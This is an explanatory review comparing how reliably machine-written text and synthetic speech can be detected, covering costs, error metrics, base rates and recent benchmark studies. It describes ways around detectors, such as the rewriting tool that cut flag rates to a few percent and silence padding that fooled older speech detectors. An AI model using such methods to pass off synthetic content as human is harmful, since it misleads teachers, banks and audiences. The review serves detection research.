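# How Well AI-Generated Text, Audio, Images and Video Can Be Detected: A Comparison

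## What does it mean for generation to outpace detection?

Generation outpaces detection when convincing synthetic material becomes easier to make faster than it becomes easier to recognise. Detection means telling the output of generative AI models from material that a person wrote, recorded or filmed. Teachers attempt it with essays, banks with voices on the telephone and newsrooms with footage. The worry that generation is outpacing detection is common, and people usually express it about AI content in general. But text, audio, images and video come from different kinds of model and give a checker different evidence, so the worry could be justified for one medium and overblown for another.

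### How models make each medium

A generator is a model that produces synthetic content. For text, the generator is a language model, which has learned from a large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of one). It chooses a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the text is complete.

Speech synthesis turns written text into sound. If the synthesiser also has a recording of a particular person, it can produce a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that sounds like that person reading words they may never have spoken. Voice conversion takes a recording of somebody else talking and replaces the voice while keeping the words and their timing. Music generators produce a song from a description of it.

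Many image generators rely on diffusion. During training, the model receives pictures with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided at each step by a text description. Video generators do much the same for a whole sequence of frames, which must be consistent with one another so that, for example, a button stays in the same place on a shirt. In text-to-video generation, the user supplies only a description. In image-to-video generation, the user also supplies a picture, which becomes the first frame, and the model generates the frames that follow.

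Full generation of this kind differs from editing, which starts with genuine material and changes part of it. A face swap puts one person's face on another's body in real footage. A lip-sync tool redraws only the mouth, so that a real speaker appears to say something new. Using a language model to polish a student's paragraph is also editing. A detector trained on face swaps can learn to rely on the seam between the altered face and the untouched background, which a fully generated video doesn't have. Image-to-video generation falls between the two, because the opening frame may be a genuine photograph while everything after it is synthetic.

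### Two comparisons, and three routes to detection

Whether generation has outpaced detection depends on two things. The first is how much money and skill it takes to make a convincing item compared with checking one. The second is how often software and people, measured separately, mistake synthetic items for genuine ones or genuine items for synthetic ones. A check might cost almost nothing but be useless, or be very accurate but too expensive to run on everything. Generation has clearly outpaced detection in a medium when making a convincing item takes less money and skill than checking one and the available checks are often wrong. If only one of those conditions holds, the claim needs qualifying.

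People can check whether content is AI-generated by using passive detectors, their own judgment, or information added at the source. A passive detector is software that judges from the content alone, with no mark planted in advance. Many are classifiers trained for this task, but a general-purpose language model can also serve as one if someone gives it a text and asks whether a person or an AI wrote it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, found that the best of these models matched trained detectors on prose. Human judges sometimes have knowledge that no software has, such as where the supposed caller really is. At the source, a generator can add a watermark, a hidden signal that a matching tool recognises later, or a file can carry a provenance record, signed data stating where it came from and how it was edited.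 Unlike passive detectors and human judgment, watermarks and provenance records need the cooperation of whoever runs the generator.

### What it costs to make an item and to check one

Price lists are an imperfect guide to cost, because vendors discount some products and mark up others, but they show what a forger or a moderator would pay. OpenAI's *Pricing* for autumn 2026 ranges from $1.20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna, a small recent model, to $50 for GPT-6 Astra. A 500-word page takes roughly 670 tokens, plus any the model uses for hidden reasoning first. For speech, Google charges $0.00225 per ten seconds until the end of December 2026 and twice that afterwards. ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs* lists speech at 4 to 8 cents a minute. It has no separate per-minute rate for a cloned voice, so the ordinary rate is the nearest guide. ElevenLabs also charges 12 cents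 a minute for voice conversion and 15 cents a minute for music. Google and OpenAI both charge about 10 cents a second for 720p video, and OpenAI's better model, Sora 2 Pro, costs three times as much at that resolution.

Forgers with their own hardware can run free models instead of paying for a commercial service. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) timed three freely downloadable video models on a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, for *DF26*, their test set of people speaking to camera. One 5-second clip took about 3 minutes with LTX 2.3, 12 with HunyuanVideo 1.5 and 33 with Wan 2.2. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, those clips would cost 15 cents, 60 cents and $1.65, compared with the commercial price of 50 cents. The 1,626 clips from these models took around 440 chip-hours in total.

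Desai and colleagues report that Pangram 4.1, a commercial text detector, costs $0.05 per 100 words. Their documents averaged 751 words, so checking a thousand of them cost $376. Checking the same thousand with GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI language model, cost $27. Costs for language models ranged from $0.75 per thousand documents for GPT-6 Luna, at a discounted batch rate, to $195 for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model on their smaller sample, but the researchers left it out of the full run because of the expense. Pangram's price seems to have risen tenfold, since its 2025 *Pricing* page listed five cents per 1,000 words.

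For the other media, this comparison has to use one vendor's prices as a proxy for the market. AI or Not's *AI Detection Pricing* offers business customers $100 of credits, which cover 20 million words, 6,600 images or 13,300 seconds of video. The audio price, half a cent per second, comes from an older list, AI or Not's *Get AI Detection API Key for Free*. That list priced images at 4 cents each, compared with about 1.5 cents now, so the audio price may also have fallen.

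| Item | Price to make | Price to check |
|---|---|---|
| Page of text (500 words) | $0.0008 to $0.034 (OpenAI) | $0.0025 (AI or Not) to $0.25 (Pangram 4.1, from Desai and colleagues) |
| Minute of speech | $0.0135 (Google) to $0.08 (ElevenLabs) | $0.30 (AI or Not, older list) |
| Image (1,024 × 1,024 pixels) | $0.034 to $0.134 (Google) | $0.015 (AI or Not) |
| Five seconds of 720p video | $0.50 (Google, OpenAI) to $1.50 (OpenAI, Sora 2 Pro) | $0.038 (AI or Not) |

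Per item, detection costs more than generation for speech, as is usually assumed, but less for images and video. Checking speech costs several times as much as faking it, while checking a 5-second video clip costs less than a tenth of making one. For text, it is unclear which costs more because two vendors' prices differ by a factor of a hundred.

Checking a clip or image costs less than generating one, but a platform that checks everything also pays to check the genuine items. If one clip in a hundred is synthetic, the platform spends about $3.76 on checks for each synthetic clip it receives, while the clip cost 50 cents to make. For images, the figures are $1.52 and 3.4 cents. A platform can spend less by checking only what spreads widely or draws complaints, but then it acts late.

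Forgers also waste some of their output, because not every item convinces. Shykula and colleagues showed muted clips to volunteers, who recognised 52.6% of the synthetic ones from the DF26 set. At that rate, a forger buying clips at 50 cents pays about $1.05 for each one that gets past a single viewer. Spending more on computing does not reliably help. Among the three open models in image-to-video mode, viewers caught clips from the quickest and cheapest model least often.

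Having a person check a short clip costs little, at least in wages. The volunteers' median time for a correct answer was 6.5 seconds, which comes to 3.6 cents at an assumed $20 an hour, nearly the same as the software's cost.

Skill is harder to quantify, but generating content now takes little of it. For DF26, the researchers took four frames from each real video, had Google's Gemini 2.5 describe the scene, and fed that description to seven generators. The commercial generators were available through a single subscription website, and the providers rejected six of roughly 800 requests. (The researchers had left out official statements, such as press briefings, to avoid breaching the platform's terms.) Checking a text takes about as little skill, since Desai and colleagues used one fixed prompt and a single document at a time. Running a research-grade video detector still means downloading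 code and model files and getting them to work.

### How researchers count mistakes

Suppose a test contains 100 synthetic clips and 100 genuine ones, and a detector flags 80 of the synthetic clips and 10 of the genuine ones. Its recall, the share of synthetic items it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of genuine items it flags, is 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are synthetic, is 80 out of 90, or 89%.

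Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on genuine items and accuracy on synthetic items, here 90% and 80%, so 85%. It is used because plain accuracy is easy to inflate. If 99 in 100 items are genuine, a program that calls everything genuine is 99% accurate but detects no synthetic items. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The volunteers who correctly identified 52.6% of DF26's synthetic clips also correctly identified 76.0% of the real ones, so their balanced accuracy was 64.3%.

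All these figures assume a yes-or-no verdict. Most detectors output a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which an item counts as synthetic. Two measures avoid tying the result to one choice of threshold. The AUC (or AUROC) is the chance that a detector scores a random synthetic item above a random genuine one. If two synthetic clips score 0.9 and 0.6 and two genuine clips score 0.7 and 0.2, the synthetic clip scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers multiply the AUC by 100, so 94.3 means 0.943. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses synthetic items as often as it flags genuine ones. A detector that misses 15 of 100 synthetic recordings and flags 15 of 100 genuine ones at the same threshold has an EER of 15%. A lower EER is better, and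 guessing gives 50%.

A detector can have a good AUC and still be unusable, because AUC averages over thresholds that would produce an intolerable number of false accusations. Desai and colleagues therefore also report recall at a threshold that keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%. They argue that for a teacher grading essays or a jury awarding a book prize, falsely accusing a writer is far worse than missing a machine-written text. That seems right for those cases, but it does not apply to every use. For a bank checking a caller's voice, missing a clone may mean losing the transfer, which is worse than having to call a real customer back.

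### The base rate

How much a false positive rate matters depends on the base rate, the share of checked items that are synthetic. Suppose a platform receives a million items and 1% of them, 10,000, are synthetic. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate correctly flags 9,000 synthetic items, but it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. If the false positive rate falls to 0.1% and nothing else changes, the false flags drop to 990 and about 90% of flags are correct.

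In symbols, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is small, the *f* term dominates unless *f* is smaller still. Raising recall from 90% to 100% in the first case would lift precision only from 15% to 17%. If half the items were synthetic, about 95% of the original detector's flags would be correct, even with its 5% false positive rate. A moderator can therefore learn very little about a feed where fakes are rare from precision measured on a test set with equal numbers of real and fake items, which is roughly how Shykula and colleagues drew their precision curves.

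The same arithmetic applies to people. The volunteers in the DF26 study wrongly called 24% of its real clips fake. If viewers with those error rates judged a million clips of which 1% were synthetic, about two in every hundred clips they called fake would be synthetic. Viewers might well adjust in practice. The volunteers did not know the proportions, and most ended up labelling about half the clips real. People who expect few fakes would presumably call fewer clips fake and miss more of the synthetic ones.

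Small tests cannot measure the false positive rates that matter most when base rates are low. DF26 has 271 genuine clips, so a single false flag is a rate of 0.37%, and no result on that set could show that a detector meets the 0.1% standard. Desai and colleagues had 9,687 English documents that they trusted to be human-written. Even a detector that flags none of those could have a true false positive rate of up to about 0.03%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb.

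### Why scores from different media do not line up

The best published scores for text, audio, images and video are not a fair way to rank the four media because the tests behind them differ too much, starting with their age. Shykula and colleagues tested nine off-the-shelf detectors (used as published, without retraining) on content from generators the detectors had not seen in training, which is called a cross-generator test. All nine were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, while the generators in the test set, DF26, came out between July 2025 and March 2026. A low score on such a test reflects outdated training data as well as any difficulty specific to video.

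Difficulty varies just as much within one medium. One of those detectors reached an AUC of 0.943 on a set of face swaps and talking faces but 0.498 on DF26, so a comparison between video and images, for example, could favor either medium depending on which video dataset was used. Results also depend on how the material was selected. DF26 excludes clips with captions, several faces or obvious technical faults so that detectors can't rely on easy clues, whereas in-the-wild content, collected from real circulation, has all of these as well as compression damage.

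The samples in the two tests also differ in length. A DF26 clip lasts five seconds and has no sound, while the average document in the text study would take about five minutes to read aloud. More material generally provides more evidence, and there is no natural way to convert between words, seconds and pixels so that both tests provide the same amount.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as fake. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues pooled label a human text as AI prose if a language model has rewritten it at all, and the lightest edits in one benchmark change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram reports AI assistance only above a threshold of editing. The researchers did not score Pangram on these rewritten texts. That is fair to Pangram, but its average therefore covers three kinds of document, while the language models' average covers four. Each kind has equal weight, although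 one of them, human prose written from a model's ideas, contains only 50 of the 36,427 documents. Researchers who study video have to decide whether a real interview with a redrawn mouth belongs in the same category as a speaker who never existed. DF26 classed both as "fake" in its viewer study, but its detector benchmark contains only fully generated clips.

Comparisons within a single test are safer. If the same detector loses far more accuracy on new generators in one medium than in another, the difference is informative even though the starting scores differ. It is also informative if software beats people on the same items in one medium but loses to them in another.

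## How reliably can software detect machine-written text?

The best software now detects nearly all text that comes straight from a current language model, and it rarely flags text that a person wrote unaided. It does much worse when a person and a model both worked on the text, or when someone used a tool to disguise it.

### Scores from word probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A detector can run a finished text through a language model and record the probability of each token in the text. People choose unexpected words more often than generators, which favour probable tokens.

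Perplexity turns those probabilities into one number. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens))

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8. If the second token is instead an unusual word with probability 0.01, the perplexity rises to about 6.3. The simplest detectors flag any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold.

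But plenty of human writing is predictable too. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays that Chinese speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays as machine-written, but almost none of a set by American eighth-graders. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which lowers perplexity.

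DetectGPT, introduced by Eric Mitchell and colleagues in 2023, tries to identify machine-written text by comparing it with slightly altered copies of itself. It computes the text's log probability, uses a second model to make dozens of copies with a few words replaced at a time, and subtracts the copies' average log probability from the original's. A generator's output tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less probable and the difference is large. Human text usually isn't at a peak, and some changes make it more probable. The method is based on "probability curvature", which is how sharply probability falls away around the text. A later version, Fast-DetectGPT, saves time by comparing each token with alternatives that the model could have produced in its place.

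Commercial labs do not release their models' full probabilities, so probability-based detectors usually rely on a small open model as a stand-in. They perform poorly on current text. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues asked 99 people to write in an editor with a built-in language model and logged every edit. This gave them 362 texts in which the origin of each word was known. They counted a text as AI-generated if at least half its tokens came from the model. Of five probability-based detectors, three flagged all the mostly human texts, and the other two flagged 96% and 99%. Some of the scores were still informative. A plain likelihood score, for example, had an AUC of 0.815. The thresholds were the bigger problem, and someone checking a new kind of text has no obvious way to choose them.

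### Trained classifiers

Developers train a classifier by collecting texts labelled as human or machine-written and adjusting a neural network until its score separates the two. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that correctly flagged 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text in the company's own tests. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

Current commercial classifiers are far better, partly because their developers choose training examples more carefully. Bradley Emi and Max Spero described Pangram's method in a 2024 technical report. They ran the classifier over a large body of human writing, collected the texts it wrongly flagged as AI-generated, and had language models write counterparts on the same topics and of similar length. Then they retrained the classifier on both. Because each pair matches in topic and length, the classifier has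 to rely on how the text is written. GPTZero, a competitor, sorts documents into "AI", "human" and "mixed" and gives a confidence level for each result.

These classifiers seem to respond mostly to a style that models acquire in post-training, when developers turn a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into a helpful assistant. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave open base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings to continue, and kept only continuations close in length to the human original. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations but 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

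So both products can fail to detect machine text that nobody has tried to disguise. Few people use base models, which don't reliably follow instructions. But the result suggests that detection depends on a style that labs could train their models to avoid, so today's high detection rates may not last.

### Prompting a general-purpose model

Asking a language model whether a text is machine-written used to work badly, and with weak models it still does. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Nano, a small model from 2025, on 306 research abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. The model flagged 46.7% of them as machine-written, although ChatGPT did not exist until 2022.

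Desai and colleagues asked a model to judge who wrote each document's prose and who came up with its ideas. Their full prompt required the model to list observations with exact quotations, weigh them and name the deciding factor before estimating AI's share of the prose and of the ideas, from 0 to 1. The researchers counted 0.5 or more as AI. On about 5,500 documents, GPT-6.1 Sol's false positive rate for ideas was 22.9% with a bare question and 2.2% with the full prompt. Its accuracy on prose rose only from 88.3% to 89.8%, so careful prompting matters much less for judging only who wrote the words.

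The explanations have an advantage over a bare score because a teacher can check a quotation, but they are not always sound. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited an old date in a text as evidence that the text predated language models. When it did so for human texts that AI had rewritten, its accuracy on the prose was 35.4%, compared with 80.3% for such texts overall. Dates may not drive the verdicts, however. When the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, the strongest models changed no more verdicts than when the researchers reran the same prompt.

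### The largest comparison

Desai and colleagues compared these methods on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and academic writing. They ran ten general-purpose models on the whole collection and 72 models from 13 labs on a sample of 860 documents. The table gives the main results for prose on the whole collection. The false positive rates cover English documents only.

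| Detector | Fully AI text caught | Human text wrongly flagged | Human ideas in AI prose caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0.00% | not scored |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.10% | 82.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.10% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 2.15% | 62.5% |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram are effectively tied, because both catch 97% of fully AI-generated text and Carbon's false positive rate comes from a single document. Every detector scores lower in the last column, which covers human texts that a model rewrote or polished.

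Accuracy has risen quickly. GPT-4o (2024) got both verdicts right 27% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) 91%. Across 61 models, accuracy correlated with a general index of capability at *r* = 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For text, progress in generation has so far brought progress in detection, because the same models can do both. The correlation doesn't prove that capability is the cause, since newer models have also trained on a web with more machine-written text, which the researchers think has probably helped. The best open-weight model they tested, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83% on prose in the smaller sample, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, so people who can't or won't send documents to a commercial lab have to use a less accurate detector.

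Since the datasets were public, the models could have seen some of the documents in training, so the researchers also tested newer material. On 200 stories from after the training cutoffs of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, accuracy on prose was at most 1.6 percentage points lower than on the older fiction. The researchers also tested 1,000 American news and opinion articles from November 2026. Nobody knew for certain who had written these, so the researchers used Pangram's verdicts as the reference. Of the articles Pangram labeled as AI, Carbon flagged 78%, Opus 5.5 flagged 77%, and Fable 5.2 flagged 95%. Either Pangram was wrong about some of those articles, or two of the best detectors missed more than a fifth of the machine-written ones. In both cases, detection would be less reliable than the main results suggest.

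One of the study's authors works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, and Pangram supplied free credits. This is a conflict of interest, though the main finding hardly favours Pangram, since it means customers could switch to a cheaper general-purpose model.

### False accusations

Other researchers have also found low false positive rates. Text from before ChatGPT is useful for measuring these rates because hardly anyone could have used AI to write it. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. If the errors were independent, that would be roughly one essay in 600 for GPTZero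 and one in 1,700 for Pangram. The researchers received free access from GPTZero but chose the test material themselves.

The bias against non-native writers also seems to have disappeared from these two products. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or applicants who had taken TOEFL or a similar test. The human documents in Desai and colleagues' collection include 657 essays by English learners, and Pangram flagged none of the English documents in their false-positive test. Schools that use older or free detectors can't rely on these results.

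The low rates also depend on how people use the tools. Isley and colleagues counted only GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" verdicts. When they also counted "mixed" verdicts and lower confidence levels, the false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. Removing formatting marks, headers and copies of the essay question before the main analysis changed the verdict on 1,015 essays (2.7% of the total), 865 of them from AI to not AI. A teacher who pastes in a whole assignment sheet could therefore get a different verdict from one who pastes in only the student's work.

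### Short texts and other languages

Most of this evidence concerns English documents of several hundred words, and Desai and colleagues note that earlier work found shorter texts harder to detect. False positives are still rare in texts as short as an abstract. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 older abstracts that Karr and colleagues collected, although with so few documents the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1%.

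Single sentences are harder to classify. When Dycke and colleagues scored each sentence of their co-written texts, Pangram wrongly flagged 34% of the human-written sentences and GPTZero 18%. The researchers also counted it as an error when GPTZero declined to judge a sentence, as it does with very short ones. Both products had the whole document, so a sentence on its own would presumably be harder still. These figures give little reason to trust a verdict on a brief social media post.

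The evidence for languages other than English is only indirect. Desai and colleagues' collection includes web pages in 24 languages, but they left all non-English text out of their false-positive test because they suspected that some of it was machine-translated. They also left out some contaminated web pages. Judging from the accuracy figures for the full collection, which include these 2,002 documents, GPT-6.1 Sol must have flagged around 5% of them, Carbon a little under 2% and Pangram less than 1%. Sol's rate is about fifty times its rate on the English set. Some of those flags may be correct, if the pages did come from translation software, but the near-zero rates for English may not hold for other languages.

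### AI-edited text and disguised text

Karr and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about the same kind of software. They took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, half from 2013 to 2015 and half from 2023 to 2025, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each. For the lightest revision, they gave Gemini only the abstract and told it to improve the prose. For the second version, they also gave it the full article. For the third, they had it write a new abstract from the article alone.

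Pangram flagged 64% of the lightest rewrites of older abstracts and 80% of the lightest rewrites of recent ones. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. The researchers treat these rewrites as a stand-in for help that many universities allow, such as polishing the English in which students express their own ideas. The edits were probably heavier than that, because the researchers asked the model for better, more human-sounding prose with at least some changes and did not limit it to correcting grammar.

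The researchers then ran every version through Undetectable AI, a commercial tool that rewrites text to avoid detection. Afterwards, Pangram and GPTZero flagged only 1.5% to 4% of the AI rewrites. Before this step, Pangram had caught about 97% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from scratch. The researchers did not check whether the disguised abstracts still made scientific sense, so a human reader might have rejected some of them.

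In a hypothetical class of 100 students, 20 hand in essays written entirely by AI, 40 write their own and have a model polish the prose, and 40 use no AI. At roughly these rates, Pangram would flag 19 of the AI essays and 26 of the polished ones. If the 20 also used the disguising tool, Pangram would flag about one of their essays, and nearly all the students accused would be ones who had only polished their own work. Whether those accusations are unfair depends on the rules of the course.

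Results for unaltered recent abstracts are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. The rates varied by subject, with Pangram flagging 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues suggest that the software treats disciplines unevenly. But it flagged no abstracts from 2013 to 2015, even in theology, so a simpler explanation is that some recent authors used AI. Scholars may also have started to write more like chatbots.

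### Why the two studies are compatible

Desai et al. and Karr et al. take opposite tones, but their results agree wherever they measure the same thing. Both found almost no false positives on text written without AI, and that Pangram catches about 97% of text that a model wrote from scratch.

The two teams differ about edited text mainly because they define an error differently. Desai and colleagues count a flag on an AI-polished abstract as correct, while Karr and colleagues count it as a risk to an honest writer. Desai's collection includes 1,307 of the AI-altered abstracts from Karr's dataset, all filed under "human ideas in AI prose". Pangram has no score in that category, so its 97% does not measure how it treats polished work.

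The studies do not conflict over disguised text either, because Desai and colleagues report no test of commercial disguising tools on this task. Karr and colleagues tested one setting of one tool against Pangram 3.2, and version 4.1 may do better. Until someone tests that, a high score is good evidence that a model wrote or reworded the text, but a low score is little evidence that no model was used if the writer had a reason to hide it.

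### Telling permitted from forbidden help

Most institutions want to know whether a writer broke a rule, and the rule often allows some use of AI. Tests on the logged texts that Dycke and colleagues collected show that current products are far from able to determine this. They scored the detectors on the easier task of identifying documents that were at least half AI-generated, using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Pangram scored 0.93 and GPTZero 0.91. Six of the eight free detectors scored no higher than 0.74, the score a detector would get by flagging every document.

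The researchers then applied a rule that allows a model only to polish language. Under this rule, Pangram and GPTZero both scored about 0.25 on individual sentences, and they flagged 60% and 54%, respectively, of the sentences that the rule allows. Neither product has access to what the writer asked the model to do, and the polished wording resembles other AI wording.

Asking separately where a text's ideas came from looks more promising. When a model had rewritten a human text, the three strongest models that Desai and colleagues ran on the full collection still attributed the ideas to a person 97% to 98% of the time. When the whole text came from AI, they attributed the ideas to AI 93% to 95% of the time. That is much closer to the distinction a teacher needs, although it would still wrongly accuse two or three of every hundred students who only had their prose polished. The method works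 less well when a student writes up a model's ideas in their own words. On the 50 short stories of this kind, those three models missed the borrowed ideas 28% to 38% of the time, while Fable 5.2 missed them in only one story.

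## How reliably can software detect synthetic speech and music?

The best speech detectors make few mistakes on most public test sets. Older detectors, including most of the free ones, do little better than guessing on voices from recent synthesisers, and compression or transmission over a call often reduces accuracy further. Music detectors can be nearly perfect on material similar to their training data, but many wrongly flag human recordings from other collections.

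### What speech detectors look for

Many speech synthesisers work in two stages. An acoustic model turns text into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each frequency has at each moment. A vocoder then turns the spectrogram into a waveform, the thousands of numbers per second that a loudspeaker converts to sound. In many newer systems, a language model instead predicts a sequence of audio tokens, which a neural codec (a compression program trained on data) decodes into sound.

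The final stage leaves traces that people rarely hear. Vocoders and codecs often have to stretch a short sequence of numbers into a long one, and a common way of doing this leaves a faint, regular pattern in the spectrum. Codecs also have a limited set of tokens, so they round the sound off slightly. Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026), who work for UncovAI, a company that sells a detector, describe both kinds of trace in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*. Simon King, a professor of speech processing at Edinburgh, reaches a similar view in an independent review, *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026). He writes that the best detectors mostly find low-level flaws in the waveform rather than odd phrasing or intonation.

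The oldest detectors use hand-designed features that summarise the energy in each frequency band over short slices of time. A classifier learns which summaries are typical of synthetic speech. King thinks these features remain useful because engineers originally designed them for genuine speech, so they are not tied to the flaws of any one synthesiser.

Other detectors, such as RawNet2 and AASIST, take the raw waveform and learn their own filters from labelled examples. AASIST also uses a network to relate patterns across different times and frequencies.

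Most of the strongest recent detectors start from a large model that has already learned what speech sounds like. One such model, XLS-R, learned from 436,000 hours of unlabelled recordings in many languages. It converts each fraction of a second of a clip into a list of numbers. The detector combines these lists into one summary of the clip, and a small classifier turns the summary into a score. Developers usually continue training the large model while they train the classifier.

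All three designs can fail on a synthesiser that was missing from their training data. *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors against 17 generators one pair at a time, so that good results on an easy generator could not hide a failure on a hard one. No detector was reliable against every generator. Generators built on neural codecs or flow matching (a relative of diffusion) were especially good at evading the leading detectors.

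### The ASVspoof challenges

Most of this work grew out of ASVspoof, a series of competitions that began in 2015. Its original aim was to protect automatic speaker verification, the software a bank might use to check that a caller's voice matches the account holder's. The organisers give every team the same labelled clips for training, then score each team's detectors on unseen clips.

King's history of the series shows the same weakness from the start. In 2015, the 16 teams detected speech from familiar synthesisers almost perfectly but did very badly on one unfamiliar text-to-speech system. In 2021 there were 54 teams, and the organisers had passed the clips through telephone connections or compressed them. No detector worked well on speech from unfamiliar methods that year either.

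Some high scores also came from flaws in the data. In the 2019 and 2021 collections, genuine recordings tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end than synthetic ones. A detector could therefore do well by measuring the silence, and a forger could defeat it by adding silence. Researchers who examined the 2021 entries found that almost all of them relied on the parts of the recording where nobody was speaking.

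These collections still matter because many free detectors were trained on them. The 2019 collection uses synthesisers from 2018 or earlier, which predate the systems that can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio.

### Two results that seem to conflict

Error rates for speech detection differ widely between two benchmarks from 2026. *Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector of the same name, which has a pooled equal error rate of 1.454% on Speech-DF-Arena, a combination of 14 public test sets. "Pooled" means that one threshold has to work for all 14. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tests eight existing models on 53,628 English and Spanish clips from real speakers and ten synthesisers, and the best has an error rate of 28.98%.

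The main reason is how the detectors were trained. Teffic-Audio has an ordinary design, with a large pretrained speech model and a classifier on top. Its developers combined 14 collections of fake speech and then changed the training in steps:

| Training method | Pooled equal error rate |
|---|---|
| All collections merged, clips drawn at random | 7.2% |
| Equal numbers of clips from each synthesiser | 6.5% |
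| More genuine speech, from five further collections | 5.4% |
| Varied distortions added to the clips | 1.5% |

The distortions, which included noise, echoes, telephone codecs and lost data packets, made by far the largest difference. RawBoost, a standard set of simulated distortions, did not help overall when used alone. The same training method also cut the pooled error of AASIST, a much smaller detector, from the 32.8% listed on the public leaderboard to 15.7%.

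Teffic-Audio had an advantage because its training data included the official training portions of several of the benchmarks. The test portions often contain different synthesisers, but they share the speakers' recording conditions and other choices made by the people who assembled the benchmarks. Its 1.3% error rate on In-the-Wild, a set of celebrity deepfakes collected from real circulation, is more reassuring because that set was not in the training data.

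Sharma and Wang, by contrast, used published models without retraining them, and several came from the ASVspoof tradition. Such detectors also do badly on Speech-DF-Arena. RawNet2's error rate is similar on both benchmarks, at 46.0% on Speech-DF-Arena and 47.0% on VoxENES. AASIST has an error rate of 0.8% on the 2019 ASVspoof test but 43.0% on In-the-Wild.

The age of the fakes probably explains some of the remaining difference. The sets in Speech-DF-Arena date from 2024 or earlier, while eight of the ten VoxENES synthesisers came out in 2025. A detector that combines a pretrained speech model with AASIST has an error rate of 19.6% on Speech-DF-Arena and 39.2% on VoxENES. The two teams may have used different versions of the detector, so the comparison is approximate.

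Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RTCFake*, tested the effect of training data more cleanly by keeping the detector's design fixed. When trained on the 2019 ASVspoof collection, the detector had an error rate of 50.3% on their test set, the same as guessing. Training on the best of eight public collections lowered the error rate to 34.0%, and training on clean clips from their own collection lowered it to 9.6%. Training material that resembles the test will always help, but a fivefold difference for one design means that an old detector's poor score is weak evidence that the voices are hard to detect.

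Neither team ran Teffic-Audio on the VoxENES clips. Until someone does, the 1.454% is too optimistic a forecast for new synthesisers, and the 28.98% understates what current detectors can do.

### Problems with the VoxENES figures

Sharma and Wang write that five of their eight detectors had error rates of 47% or more, but their results list only four. One of the other four, ECAPA-TDNN, was designed to verify speakers rather than detect fakes, so they adapted it by measuring how far each clip was from the average of genuine speech.

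The way the clips were processed is a bigger problem. Each synthetic clip has ten altered copies, with added noise or compression, for example. The dataset lists 46,000 altered synthetic clips but no altered genuine ones, so the detectors seem to have had to distinguish processed fakes from unprocessed real speech.

White noise lowered the best detector's error rate from 26.7% to 17.4% and RawNet2's from 51.3% to 27.9%, even though it should hide a synthesiser's traces. Sharma and Wang suggest that noise affects real and synthetic speech differently. A simpler explanation is that only the fakes had noise, so the detectors could use it to identify them.

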